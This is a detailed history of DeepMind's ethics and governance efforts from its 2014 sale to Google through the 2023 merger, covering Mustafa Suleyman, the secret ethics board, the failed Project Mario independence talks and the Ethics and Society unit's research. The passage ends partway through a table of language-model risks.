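# DeepMind's policy and ethics work from the 2014 sale to Google to the 2023 merger with Google Brain

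## Mustafa Suleyman and the origins of DeepMind's policy work

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, an artificial intelligence company, in London in 2010. Its website gave its long-term aim as "to solve intelligence" (quoted in Invezz, 2021) by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Google bought the company in January 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, Google's in-house AI research team, in April 2023. In the years between, DeepMind became famous for AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go. It also asked Google for an ethics board, opened a research unit on the social effects of AI and hired people to deal with governments and civil society, and much of that work began with Suleyman.

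### The founders and the sale

Hassabis, the chief executive, had been a child chess prodigy and a teenage programmer before studying computer science at Cambridge and earning a doctorate in neuroscience. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) tells the company's history largely through him. Legg was the AI researcher of the three, with a doctorate from what is now USI in Lugano, Switzerland. Suleyman came from social work and politics. According to O'Reilly's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a short speaker's biography, he left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service, worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, then mayor of London, and helped start a consultancy, Reos Partners. He was DeepMind's chief product officer until the sale.

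Google confirmed the purchase on 26 January 2014 but declined to give a price, so all the published figures come from other sources. *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (Oreskovic and Roumeliotis, 2014) repeated a figure of $400 million from the technology news site Re/code, which had not revealed its source. The Guardian first printed the same figure, then revised its story to £400 million, or $650 million. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* also gave £400 million. *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014), from Legg's former university, USI, gave $500 million and added that Google had offered better terms than Facebook. The reported prices therefore range from $400 million to $650 million. Some of that spread may simply come from confusing dollars with pounds, since the number 400 appears in both currencies.

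DeepMind stayed in London. City A.M. reported that it would answer to Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, and ultimately to Alan Eustace, a senior vice president. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind became an Alphabet subsidiary alongside Google. This led to years of dispute between DeepMind and Google over how independent DeepMind could be. The 2023 merger with Google Brain settled the dispute in Google's favour. Hassabis became head of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and Dean became its chief scientist. In its announcement, Google DeepMind promised a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research.

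The main events run as follows:

- **2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind.
- **January 2014:** Google buys the company and agrees to set up an ethics and safety board.
- **August 2015:** DeepMind holds a private meeting on AGI safety. Google announces its reorganisation under Alphabet.
- **February 2016:** Suleyman launches DeepMind Health, which builds tools for Britain's National Health Service (NHS).
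- **September 2016:** DeepMind and several large technology companies announce the Partnership on AI, a non-profit for work with civil society and academics on AI practice.
- **October 2017:** The company launches its research unit, DeepMind Ethics and Society.
- **March and April 2019:** Google announces an outside council on AI ethics and dissolves it within days.
- **August 2019:** Suleyman goes on leave.
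- **December 2019:** Suleyman moves to Google.
- **May 2021:** The Wall Street Journal reports that DeepMind has failed in its bid for more independence.
- **January 2022:** Suleyman leaves Google.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain.

### Head of Applied

After the sale, Suleyman ran Applied, the division that turned DeepMind's research into products for health, energy and Google's own services. In *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*, Turner and Bergen (2019) describe him as a key public face for the company, the founder who talked to officials and audiences about AI's potential benefits and the limits it needed. On his website, Suleyman says he led "applied research and commercialisation" at DeepMind, and he lists ethics and policy among his teams' areas of work.

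Suleyman was responsible for shipping products, and he was also the founder who pressed hardest for outsiders to check them. This combination was most awkward in health, where Applied built Streams, a hospital app that drew heavy criticism over patient data.

Suleyman's commitment to oversight is well documented, though much of the detail comes from him. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit whose podcast often covers AI risk, he said he had spent "a huge amount" of his ten years at DeepMind trying to make external oversight a core part of how the company was governed. He called it "a pretty painful exercise" because "Naturally, power doesn't want that." In June 2015, more than a year after the sale, he told an audience in London that Google was assembling academics, policy researchers, economists, philosophers and lawyers to work on the ethics of AI. Three or four people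 were working on it at that point.

### What he said in public, 2015 to 2018

The founders published a joint essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines*, on the website Edge at the start of 2015. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) called safety and ethics a topic "we should all be thinking about very seriously". They also wrote that human-level AI was not around the corner. It would take "a generation of talented researchers", which would give the field time to come to grips with the ethical questions.

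Suleyman was blunter that June, at a Bloomberg conference on AI in London. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report by Amir Mizroch, reproduced in Madan's *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. He said existential risk had "become a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues" and had "completely overshadowed the debate". He said AI would be a powerful tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", as people do with washing machines or tractors. Business Insider's *Google*, a second report of the talk, adds that he spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought more worth worrying about.

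Mizroch opens the article by writing that Google's researchers call anyone who warns of destruction by AI "preposterous". In the quotation lower down, Suleyman used the word more narrowly, to describe the idea of spending time now on "consciousness and robot rights".

Over the next three years he moved on to other subjects. In June 2016 he gave a public lecture at Oxford on the "ethical stewardship" of AI. Oxford Neuroscience's *Bellwether Lecture* (2016), which advertised the event, warned that it would not be filmed because of its content. Late that year he spoke about prejudice in software at a technology conference in London. According to Brown, in *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman*, he said that unless designers think consciously about how they build systems, "we are destined to project our biases and our judgments into our technical systems." He also promised there that the Partnership on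 AI's board would have as many independent members as corporate ones.

By late 2017 he had turned to the conduct of technology companies. The RSA (2017), a London society devoted to social improvement, asked in its notice for his President's Lecture whether any model of governance had held corporations to the public good, and said he would argue for "up-ending the processes by which technology is developed and deployed". In *DeepMind’s Mustafa Suleyman*, an article for Wired, Suleyman (2018) predicted that the ethics, safety and social impact of AI would become one of the most pressing fields of study that year. He complained that the industry replaced hard value judgments with numbers it could optimise, noting that it is far simpler to count likes than to understand what being liked does to a person's self-esteem. He also wanted new ways of making decisions "that include the public directly",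 which he admitted would be a radical change for a sector used to deciding alone.

Suleyman made a similar case in The Economist, writing in *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress* that AI should be used to tackle inequality, preventable disease and climate change. In April 2018 he spoke at Cambridge. The Bennett Institute for Public Policy's *New technology and the future of public policy* (2018) billed the event as a talk on how policy-makers should harness AI. According to Time, he signed an open letter the same year endorsing a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. This was consistent with a condition of the 2014 sale that barred Google from using DeepMind's work for military purposes.

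The Wired article is the best guide to Suleyman's public priorities in this period, because he wrote it himself and the full text survives. It discusses bias, inequality and giving the public a voice, but does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which DeepMind was founded to build.

### The distraction and the meeting

In August 2015, Suleyman helped convene a private meeting on AGI safety at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Two months earlier he had called existential risk a distraction, but he was not objecting to safety work in general. He contrasted existential risk with "core ethics and safety issues" and described AI as a tool whose capabilities people limit. A meeting of outsiders was one way to start working out who would set those limits.

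In his own later explanation, Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that talk of superintelligence had been "premature" in 2015, and still was in 2018 and 2020. He said it "isolated people that we wanted to get on our side", especially in policy circles, where listeners heard about machines taking over and decided the subject was not for them. He already knew the subject by then. He recalled a 2011 conference in Oxford, perhaps the first on AGI safety, where participants passed round a sheet of paper and wrote down when they expected AGI to arrive.

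Tact alone does not seem to explain this line, however, because he kept using it once the public was ready to take AI seriously. In the same September 2023 interview, he said it had become easy to persuade people that AI mattered, because anyone could try a chatbot. Yet within weeks, Fortune (2023) quoted his remark in MIT Technology Review that "the existential-risk stuff" was "a completely bonkers distraction" from privacy, bias, facial recognition and online moderation. Earlier that year, he had signed a public statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. He thus repeated the 2015 pairing in 2023, when he had left Google and had far less reason to be discreet.

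Suleyman was a Google executive when he spoke in June 2015, and his reassurance suited his employer at a time when Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were all warning about AI. That may have partly influenced what he said. But he also told the same audience that he agreed with critics of the ethics board's secrecy and had said so to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He would hardly have told them this if his only concern had been to protect Google.

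The explanation that fits best is a view Suleyman set out in 2023 and may well have held earlier. He distinguished misuse, meaning people doing harm with AI, from autonomy, meaning systems that act beyond human control. He considered misuse the near-term problem and put autonomy roughly a decade off, though he gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that time. Someone with this view can want institutions for AGI built early and quietly, and still be exasperated when the public argument is about little besides AGI. The weakness of this explanation is that he gave his account eight years after the event, to a sympathetic interviewer, in the week his book on the dangers of AI came out.

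### Departure

DeepMind placed Suleyman on leave in August 2019. Turner and Bergen linked the decision to controversy over some of the projects he had led. The company gave no reason, but told Digital Health that he was "taking some time out right now after ten hectic years", that the decision was mutual and that it expected him back by the end of the year (*Google DeepMind co-founder placed on leave ‘until end of the year’*, 2019).

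He did not return to DeepMind. On 5 December, Hassabis announced in a company post that Suleyman was leaving for Google. BusinessLIVE's *Deepmind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman set for role at Google* (2019) described the role as unspecified. Suleyman himself announced that he would work with a team looking at the opportunities and impacts of applied AI, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind founder leaves to take up separate AI role with Google* (2019).

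A different explanation for the leave came out in early 2021. Staff had complained about how Suleyman treated them, and an outside law firm had investigated his management style. The Standard's *DeepMind co founder Mustafa Suleyman investigated over management style* quoted the companies as saying that he had since taken professional training and was "not managing large teams". The companies would not disclose the law firm's findings, which remain unknown. Suleyman accepted that he had driven people "too hard" and that his style was at times "not constructive", and he apologised "unequivocally to those who were affected".

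At Google, Suleyman became vice president for AI product management and policy. He left in January 2022 for the investment firm Greylock (Advanced Television, *DeepMind founder leaves Google*, 2022). In an interview marking the move, he said of the oversight boards and ethical charters he had tried, "I'm not sure that we can say it was definitely successful," though he still thought "radical experimentation" was essential (Silicon UK, *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*). Later in 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, a chatbot company, and in 2024 he became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a post he still holds.

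### The surviving evidence

Three kinds of sources document the work Suleyman began. Insiders' recollections, and the books and articles reporters based on them, are the only sources on the private talks with Google, but the insiders have reputations to protect and some have fallen out. Mallaby, for example, spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and also drew on Suleyman, described in the book's publicity as Hassabis's "estranged cofounder". DeepMind's own publications show exactly what the company promised and when, but the company chose what to publish, and an announcement is poor evidence that anyone carried out the plan. Parliament, regulators and outside bodies had less reason to flatter DeepMind, and some could demand answers from it. Their papers are the most reliable of the three on the subjects they examined, mainly patient data and public policy, but contain little about the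 private talks between DeepMind and Google.

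## The ethics board and the independence talks, as insiders and reporters describe them

Google did not mention the ethics board when it confirmed the purchase in January 2014. The public learned of it through a leak that month, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepMind had pushed for a board to set rules for how Google could use DeepMind's technology, and that Google had agreed. The founders later confirmed this, and Suleyman said in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that they had made the board a condition of the sale. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's history of the company, describes Suleyman as the DeepMind leader most eager to press Google for the board. The founders also got Google to promise to keep their technology out of military and surveillance work.

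### What the board could decide

The strongest claim about the board's powers came in 2019, when Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, an article for the Economist's magazine 1843, that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the contract prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

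Hodson's account of the contract came from a person familiar with the deal, who also said it was legally binding. Some retellings then made the claim stronger. Futurism said that Hassabis and his original team controlled the board, whereas 9to5Google reported only a rumour that the three founders were among its members.

Neither company has published the agreement, and if it already kept AGI out of Google's hands, the founders had less reason to spend the following years bargaining for independence. Perhaps it covered only AGI and left Google in charge of everything DeepMind made in the meantime. Google acted as if it had that control in 2018, when it absorbed DeepMind's health business. Hodson's sources, who had signed non-disclosure agreements and spoke anonymously, described anger inside DeepMind at the move. The founders may also have doubted that the contract would hold, since enforcing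 it could have meant DeepMind suing its own parent company.

### The unnamed members

The Guardian asked Google and DeepMind several times about the board. By January 2017, three years after the sale, neither company had told the newspaper who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had formally met.

The year before, Hassabis had told MIT Technology Review that the board's members were philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople and that their names would probably come out "shortly", according to an extract in the blog post *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly, 2016). The names never came out. In the same interview, Hassabis said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments because their work was nowhere near the point of concern.

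In October 2017, when DeepMind launched its Ethics and Society unit, Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* pointed out that the older ethics board was still secret. Suleyman said then that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, a problem ten to thirty years away. This helps explain why the board played no visible part in the row over NHS patient data, where DeepMind relied on a separate Independent Review Panel. It also suggests that the board had very little to do, since AGI did not exist.

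Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch thought the company should name the ethics board's members or at least explain why it would not, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society*. Without the names, outsiders could not tell whether the members were independent of Google or whether the board existed in more than name.

### The meeting at SpaceX

Accounts conflict even on when the board first met, with one placing the meeting at the August 2015 gathering at SpaceX and another in early 2016. A news report from the time, *Google to talk AI ethics with top minds in the industry*, may explain the later date. Hassabis had announced that he and other leading AI researchers would meet in New York in early 2016 to debate ethical issues, though the report does not identify that gathering as the board.

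The two dates may refer to different bodies. Hassabis told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that DeepMind had an internal ethics board and that he was working on a similar external one, to be shared among several companies. Years later, people could easily call either one "the ethics board". Suleyman used almost the same phrase in 2023 for a third body, a council that Google set up in 2019.

The SpaceX meeting failed by all accounts. Walter Isaacson, in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, calls it the first and only meeting of a safety council that Google had agreed to create. Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away convinced the Google side would accept nothing that limited its power. DeepMind had tried to bring powerful outsiders into its confidence. That December, within four months of the meeting, two who had attended, Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, were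 among the backers of a new rival laboratory, OpenAI. Any future board with outside members would face the same difficulty, because the people who knew enough about AI to be useful often had their own interests in it.

### Project Mario

After the SpaceX meeting, DeepMind's founders stopped relying on an advisory body and tried to change who controlled the company. Mallaby gives the fullest history of the talks with Google, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario. He relies on Hassabis and Suleyman, who both wanted a deal and did not get one, and the draft agreements remain unpublished.

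The first design was a 3-3-3 board, with three seats each for DeepMind, Alphabet and independent members. A company that owns a subsidiary outright can normally choose all its directors. Under this design, either company would have needed the votes of two independents to win a majority, so Alphabet could have been outvoted on how to use DeepMind's technology while still owning and funding DeepMind. The independents would have decided every dispute between the two companies, so much would have depended on who chose them.

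In 2016 the talks produced a term sheet, a summary of a proposed deal that the parties normally sign before the binding contracts. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected that AI was central to Google's products. The objection was serious because DeepMind's systems were already reducing the energy that Google's data centres used, and Google's leaders were telling investors and the public that the company's future lay in AI. A board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats could have withheld work that Google's main business needed. Google had less reason to loosen its control as DeepMind became more useful.

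The founders then looked for money elsewhere. They planned to raise $5 billion, of which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. DeepMind depended on Google to cover its losses, which reached £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At that rate $5 billion would have lasted about seven and a half years, though the losses were still rising. Outside money would have removed Google's simplest argument for control, that it paid for the research, but Google would still have owned DeepMind. The founders could threaten to leave and start again, but they could not take DeepMind with them unless Google agreed.

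In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff about a more radical plan to turn DeepMind into a global interest company, with no shares or dividends and a charter binding it to the public interest. Suleyman described the legal form to 80,000 Hours as a company limited by guarantee. In British law, such a company has no shareholders, only members who promise to pay a small sum if it fails. Many charities use this form. The directors would have had to consider everyone with a stake in their decisions. The charter would have set out an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and the company could have spent large parts of its income on scientific and social projects.

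This plan went much further than the 3-3-3 board, which would have left Alphabet as the owner. Without shares, Alphabet would have had no vote and no claim on profits. Its influence would have depended on what the contracts gave it in return for funding. A second term sheet, in 2018, provided for $15 billion over ten years, or $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's loss in 2019. The deal, which collapsed, would have had Google pay more for DeepMind than it was already paying and own none of it.

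### How the talks ended

Suleyman and reporters who covered the talks explain the collapse differently. Suleyman attributes it to the failure of the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced in March 2019. According to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, Google created the council to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reported that the council would have had eight members and met four times that year. It was to discuss subjects including military work, biased algorithms and the use of AI by authoritarian states.

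By Suleyman's account, the council could not block a technology and would have seen only what the company chose to show it. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics inside and outside Google objected to her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members came under pressure to resign, and some did. Google closed the council little more than a week after announcing it, before it had met.

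Suleyman said he and his colleagues had spent two years getting the council started. He recalled that when Alphabet's leaders saw it fall apart, they "basically just got cold feet" about the global interest company because they expected it to fall apart too.

The episode cannot be the whole explanation, though it may well have hardened opinion at Alphabet. In Mallaby's account, Pichai had raised his commercial objection years before the council existed. Suleyman's memory of the council is also imperfect, since he said it had nine members. The talks with DeepMind then went on for another two years. In May 2021, Parmy Olson of the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had told staff in late April that the talks were over, almost four years after the announcement of the global interest company.

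Olson's sources said Google refused for a financial reason. According to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarised her article, the founders asked for the legal structure of a non-profit, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the founders also proposed a partial spin-out, which suggests they were willing to settle for less.

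The reporters agree with Mallaby on the main point, that DeepMind asked for a structure that would take control away from Google and Google refused. DeepMind did not deny this. Its spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had "operational autonomy". Two years later, Suleyman said more bluntly that "in a way DeepMind was never independent".

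Olson also reported that a different ethics board, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, would oversee DeepMind's future work. Most of its members were senior Google executives, although the founders had wanted a check on Google seven years earlier, in 2014. Olson did not say what had become of the original board, and the company has never announced that it dissolved that board. If Hodson's source was right about the 2014 contract, the original board still had a claim to any AGI DeepMind might build, and nobody has explained publicly how the two boards were related.

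### The lesson the founders drew

By Mallaby's account, Hassabis and Suleyman both concluded that governance structures of this kind are futile. Hassabis decided he could do more through his own influence inside Google. When 80,000 Hours asked Suleyman for a realistic way to give outsiders more say, he said, "Well, I'm really stuck." He recalled that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had visited DeepMind nearly every week for years, and doubted that the visits had made much difference. He thought security consultants might do better as outside testers, because their business depends on keeping clients' secrets, and they could still state publicly whether a company met a standard.

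There is some support for their pessimism. DeepMind secured a signed agreement for the 2014 board while it could still refuse to sell, but there is no public sign that the board ever decided anything. Google's management did not veto the 2019 council, which failed because its critics would not accept one of its members. Suleyman saw this as a general problem. He doubted that a company's staff would tolerate a board that represents the public, because it would include people whose views many of them find offensive. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but when it did so in November 2023, he was back in his post within days.

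But the two most ambitious designs, the 3-3-3 board and the global interest company, never came into force, so their failure cannot show how they would have worked. They failed because Google could refuse them, as the founders had sold the company in 2014 and left most questions of control for later. Before the sale, the founders could bargain with a rival offer from Facebook and a team that Google badly wanted, while afterwards they had term sheets, a pledge from Hoffman and the threat of resignation. Project Mario is good evidence that founders cannot expect to negotiate control back from an owner that has come to depend on their work, but much weaker evidence against outside control that founders secure before they sell.

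Hassabis's alternative also has a weakness, because personal influence lasts only as long as the person's position. It served him well for several years, and in 2023 he became head of Google's combined AI operation. By 2026 his position looked less secure. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a Semafor report that he had handed day-to-day management to Koray Kavukcuoglu about a year earlier. He had reportedly found management unfulfilling, and nobody had forced him out. But Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that after a reshuffle that August made him chairman, some employees wondered whether he would eventually leave altogether.

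Hassabis still supports outside control. In July 2026 he called on the United States to create a watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Unlike every version of Project Mario, such a regulator would not need Google's consent.

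### The limits on military use and surveillance

The other promise from 2014, on military and surveillance use, did not last either. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google published AI principles that similarly ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both commitments in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security.

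Hassabis, who had helped obtain the original promise, put his name to a policy that no longer contained it. He may have changed his mind. Much had changed since 2014, and the post presented the new policy as a response to global competition over AI. He may also have had little choice, as an executive of a company that wanted government contracts.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Google DeepMind's main product, Gemini, as the first model available on it. By August 2026 the laboratory had been through what Fortune called "a very public fight with its own staff" over defence contracts. Because the terms of the 2014 sale remain secret, the employees who objected could not cite the clause or find out whether Google had formally cancelled it.

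## DeepMind Ethics and Society: what it promised and what it published

DeepMind launched its Ethics and Society unit on 3 October 2017, while its leaders were negotiating with Google in private. Unlike the 2014 ethics board, the unit had named leaders, named advisers and published principles. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, gave it two aims: "to help technologists put ethics into practice", and to help the public foresee and steer what AI would do to their lives. They started from the premise that AI should stay under "meaningful human control", and wrote that working out what this meant in practice would take research. The unit would do some of that research itself and pay outsiders to do the rest.

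### Staff, Fellows and partners

Verity Harding, who had come from politics and Google's policy staff, led the unit with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant who had advised DeepMind on policy. IBTimes UK reported that they had eight staff and that the unit had been in development for more than 18 months. AI Business' *Google's DeepMind Forms New AI Ethics Group* (2017) reported plans to expand to around 25 people within a year. It is unclear whether the unit ever grew that large.

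In July 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled against the hospital trust that had given DeepMind patient records. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) commented that the unit's announcement would "go some way to repair the damage" to the company's image. The ruling cannot have been DeepMind's original reason for setting up the unit, because preparation had begun by the spring of 2016. But reporters had started asking about the patient records that same spring, so those questions may have been a factor, and the ruling may have affected when DeepMind chose to announce the unit.

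Six unpaid Fellows advised the unit from outside. DeepMind's review of the year, *2017* (2017), named five of them: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his book on the dangers of superintelligent machines; Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations' climate talks; James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute; and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. The sixth was Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been a technology adviser in Barack Obama's White House.

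The Fellows had little formal power. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, quoted DeepMind's description of their job as "oversight, critical feedback and guidance" on the unit's research strategy and programme of work. They could influence what the unit studied, but they had no vote on what DeepMind built and no duty to report to the public. The Independent Review Panel, which examined DeepMind's health work, did publish an annual report. Science Trends reported that members of a review panel, including Richard Horton, editor of The Lancet, would also check the Ethics and Society unit's conclusions, but it seems to have confused the two bodies. Not all the Fellows stayed independent of Google. Manyika joined the company as a senior vice president in 2022.

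The unit also began with nine partner institutions. BrainStation's *DeepMind's New Research Team is Diving into AI Ethics* described them as academic institutions, non-profits and charities. It named two of them, a policy research institute at the University of Bath and the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank.

### Principles and research themes

Legassick and Harding wrote that they had drawn up the unit's five principles with the Fellows, other academics and civil society. Digital Watch's *DeepMind launches Ethics & Society Unit* lists them as social benefit, rigorous and evidence-based research, openness, a diversity of disciplines, and collaboration. Most of these are too general for anyone to show that the company broke them. The principle of openness was more specific. According to Science Trends, the unit promised that its research grants would be unrestricted,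 that it would not try to influence the results of studies it commissioned, and that researchers who worked with it would disclose its funding.

One of the unit's six research themes was privacy, transparency and fairness. Under it, the unit asked how to protect people whose records train AI systems and how to stop those systems repeating old discrimination. Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac of DeepMind addressed the second question in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019). They proposed drawing a diagram of what causes what in a set of data before judging whether a system is fair. If a university admits fewer women, the cause may be that admissions staff mark women down, or that women apply to departments with fewer places. The overall admission rates look the same in both cases, but the diagram separates the two routes, so that people can argue about which is unfair and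 a designer can remove the influence of that route alone.

Under the theme of morality and values, the unit asked whose values an AI system should follow. This work led to the most influential philosophical paper by the company's ethics staff. The governance and accountability theme covered the rules and institutions that AI would need, and much of the resulting work was public consultation. Under managing AI risk, the unit asked what new dangers would appear when AI systems interact with each other and with human institutions, and how people could remain in control. A large study of language models came closest to answering those questions.

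The economic impact theme seems to have produced the least work, although Coyle, Sachs and Manyika all worked on economics. DeepMind's ethics researchers discussed jobs and inequality mainly in passing, in papers on other subjects. The last theme, AI and the world's large problems, included climate change. DeepMind's scientists and product teams did most of the company's work on these problems, and the ethics staff's role was to advise on the consequences of that work.

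### Events and commissioned research

DeepMind planned to start publishing the unit's research in 2018, and public events came first. Late in 2017 the company arranged a session on algorithmic bias and autonomous weapons at a Wired conference, with speakers from Human Rights Watch and the British armed forces. The day after the unit's launch, the Royal Society (2017), Britain's national academy of sciences, announced a joint series of public lectures with DeepMind. The series ran through 2018, and one lecture that June was on algorithmic fairness. Public awareness of the field was low, as the society had found that only one in ten people in Britain recognised the term "machine learning" (Royal Society's *You and AI*).

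The unit's most substantial commission went to the RSA, the society where Suleyman had lectured in 2017. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Balaram, Greenham and Leonard, 2018), acknowledged the support of DeepMind's Ethics and Society programme, so the unit did pay for research that came out in the promised year. In April 2018, the polling company YouGov worked with the RSA to survey 2,074 British adults about automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or informs decisions about people. Only 32 percent knew that AI was used for decisions at all, and 9 percent knew of its use in criminal justice. Sixty percent opposed using such systems in criminal justice or in the workplace.

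The RSA then held a citizens' jury, in which a small group of ordinary people hears from experts, deliberates and gives a verdict. A market research firm recruited between 25 and 29 people to reflect the population of England and Wales. They met on four days in 2018 and considered when, if ever, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems. Experts presented cases from recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice.

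Some of the jurors' answers were more favourable than the survey would suggest. They were open to letting software decide on their own pay rises or promotions if they knew the criteria, because they thought it might judge them without bias. They broadly supported using software in the NHS but worried that insurers might get hold of the data. They were most suspicious of facial recognition by the police, which the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* attributed to low trust in the police. They generally wanted trained people to make the decisions and software to make predictions. They also asked for independent audits, a legal right to an explanation and a right of appeal.

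DeepMind paid for the jury, but the RSA said that the company had "played no role in the process of devising or delivering" it. This is the clearest case of the unit keeping its promise on funding, since the RSA disclosed the money and ran the study itself. The jury's weaknesses were its small size and its reliance on RSA staff to write the summaries of its discussions, though the jurors checked them. It also considered automated decisions in general, so its verdict did not commit DeepMind to anything. The jury let members of the public give their views but did not give them the part in companies' decisions that Suleyman had called for in Wired.

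### Gabriel on whose values to use

DeepMind's own ethics researchers published their best-known papers in 2020 and 2021. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at the company, published *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* in 2020. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, and Gabriel pointed out that "what people want" can mean at least six things.

Gabriel favoured aligning a system with values, meaning what it morally ought to do, and proposed principles that would give instructions, intentions, preferences and interests each their due place. He saw problems with relying on any one of these alone. A system that follows literal instructions can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. One that follows the intention behind the instructions may help people who intend harm. One that infers preferences from behaviour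 may get them wrong, because people often act on bad information or against their own good. A system could instead work out what a person would prefer if they were rational and well informed, or what is actually in their interest, but serving one person perfectly in either sense could still hurt everyone else.

But people disagree about morality, and he did not think that designers should settle the matter by finding the true theory and programming it in. Even if they found it, others would reasonably object to having it imposed on them. He argued that the task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. He considered three ways of doing so:

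- **Overlap:** look for principles that different moral traditions already share, with human rights as a likely candidate.
- **The veil of ignorance:** ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, a device of the philosopher John Rawls.
- **Social choice:** combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

Each approach has an obvious weakness. Shared principles may be too vague to guide a machine, a choice behind the veil is hypothetical, and a vote can override a minority. Gabriel showed that no technical method of alignment can avoid the problem, because even a system that only learns from behaviour depends on someone deciding whose behaviour it should learn from. He did not claim to have solved it.

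DeepMind researchers including Laura Weidinger, Kevin McKee and Gabriel tested the veil experimentally in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Across five studies, 2,508 participants played a tree-harvesting game in which some had better land than others, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. Those who did not know which land they would get were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off player. The result shows that the veil can change real choices, but it does not settle whether companies should use it.

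### Decolonial AI

*Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed (DeepMind), Marie-Therese Png (Oxford) and William Isaac (DeepMind), is a more political work. It argues that colonial rule created unequal relations of power that outlasted the empires, and that AI can reproduce them in three ways. Algorithmic oppression is the unfair treatment of one group for the benefit of another, as when predictive policing sends more officers to neighbourhoods that are already heavily policed. Exploitation includes the low pay of workers, often in poorer countries, who label data for AI companies. Dispossession occurs when a few powerful states and companies write the rules for everyone else.

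Mohamed and his co-authors give the example of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, planning to use them later in Britain and the United States. Weaker data protection in Nigeria and Kenya made the tests low-risk for the company. They asked AI researchers to examine the assumptions behind their own methods, to learn from the people their systems affect, and to build political communities that could resist these patterns.

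The argument for the colonial comparison depends on whether the history helps people predict who will be harmed by a new technology, and the Cambridge Analytica case is a fair example of that. It does not require a badly paid contract to be as bad as conquest, though a sceptic could still say that the comparison stretches the word "colonial" too far. The proposed remedies are vaguer than the account of the problem. In 2022 Isaac, Mohamed and Gabriel took up one of these remedies with Abeba Birhane and others in *Power to the People?*, which examined when taking part in AI projects gives communities real influence and when it merely extracts free work from them.

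### The harms of language models

In December 2021, Weidinger and 22 co-authors published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. It came out alongside Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, which was larger than OpenAI's GPT-3. ChatGPT was still a year away. The paper described 21 risks in six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model repeats stereotypes or works worse in some languages |
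| Information hazards | A model reveals private details from its training data |
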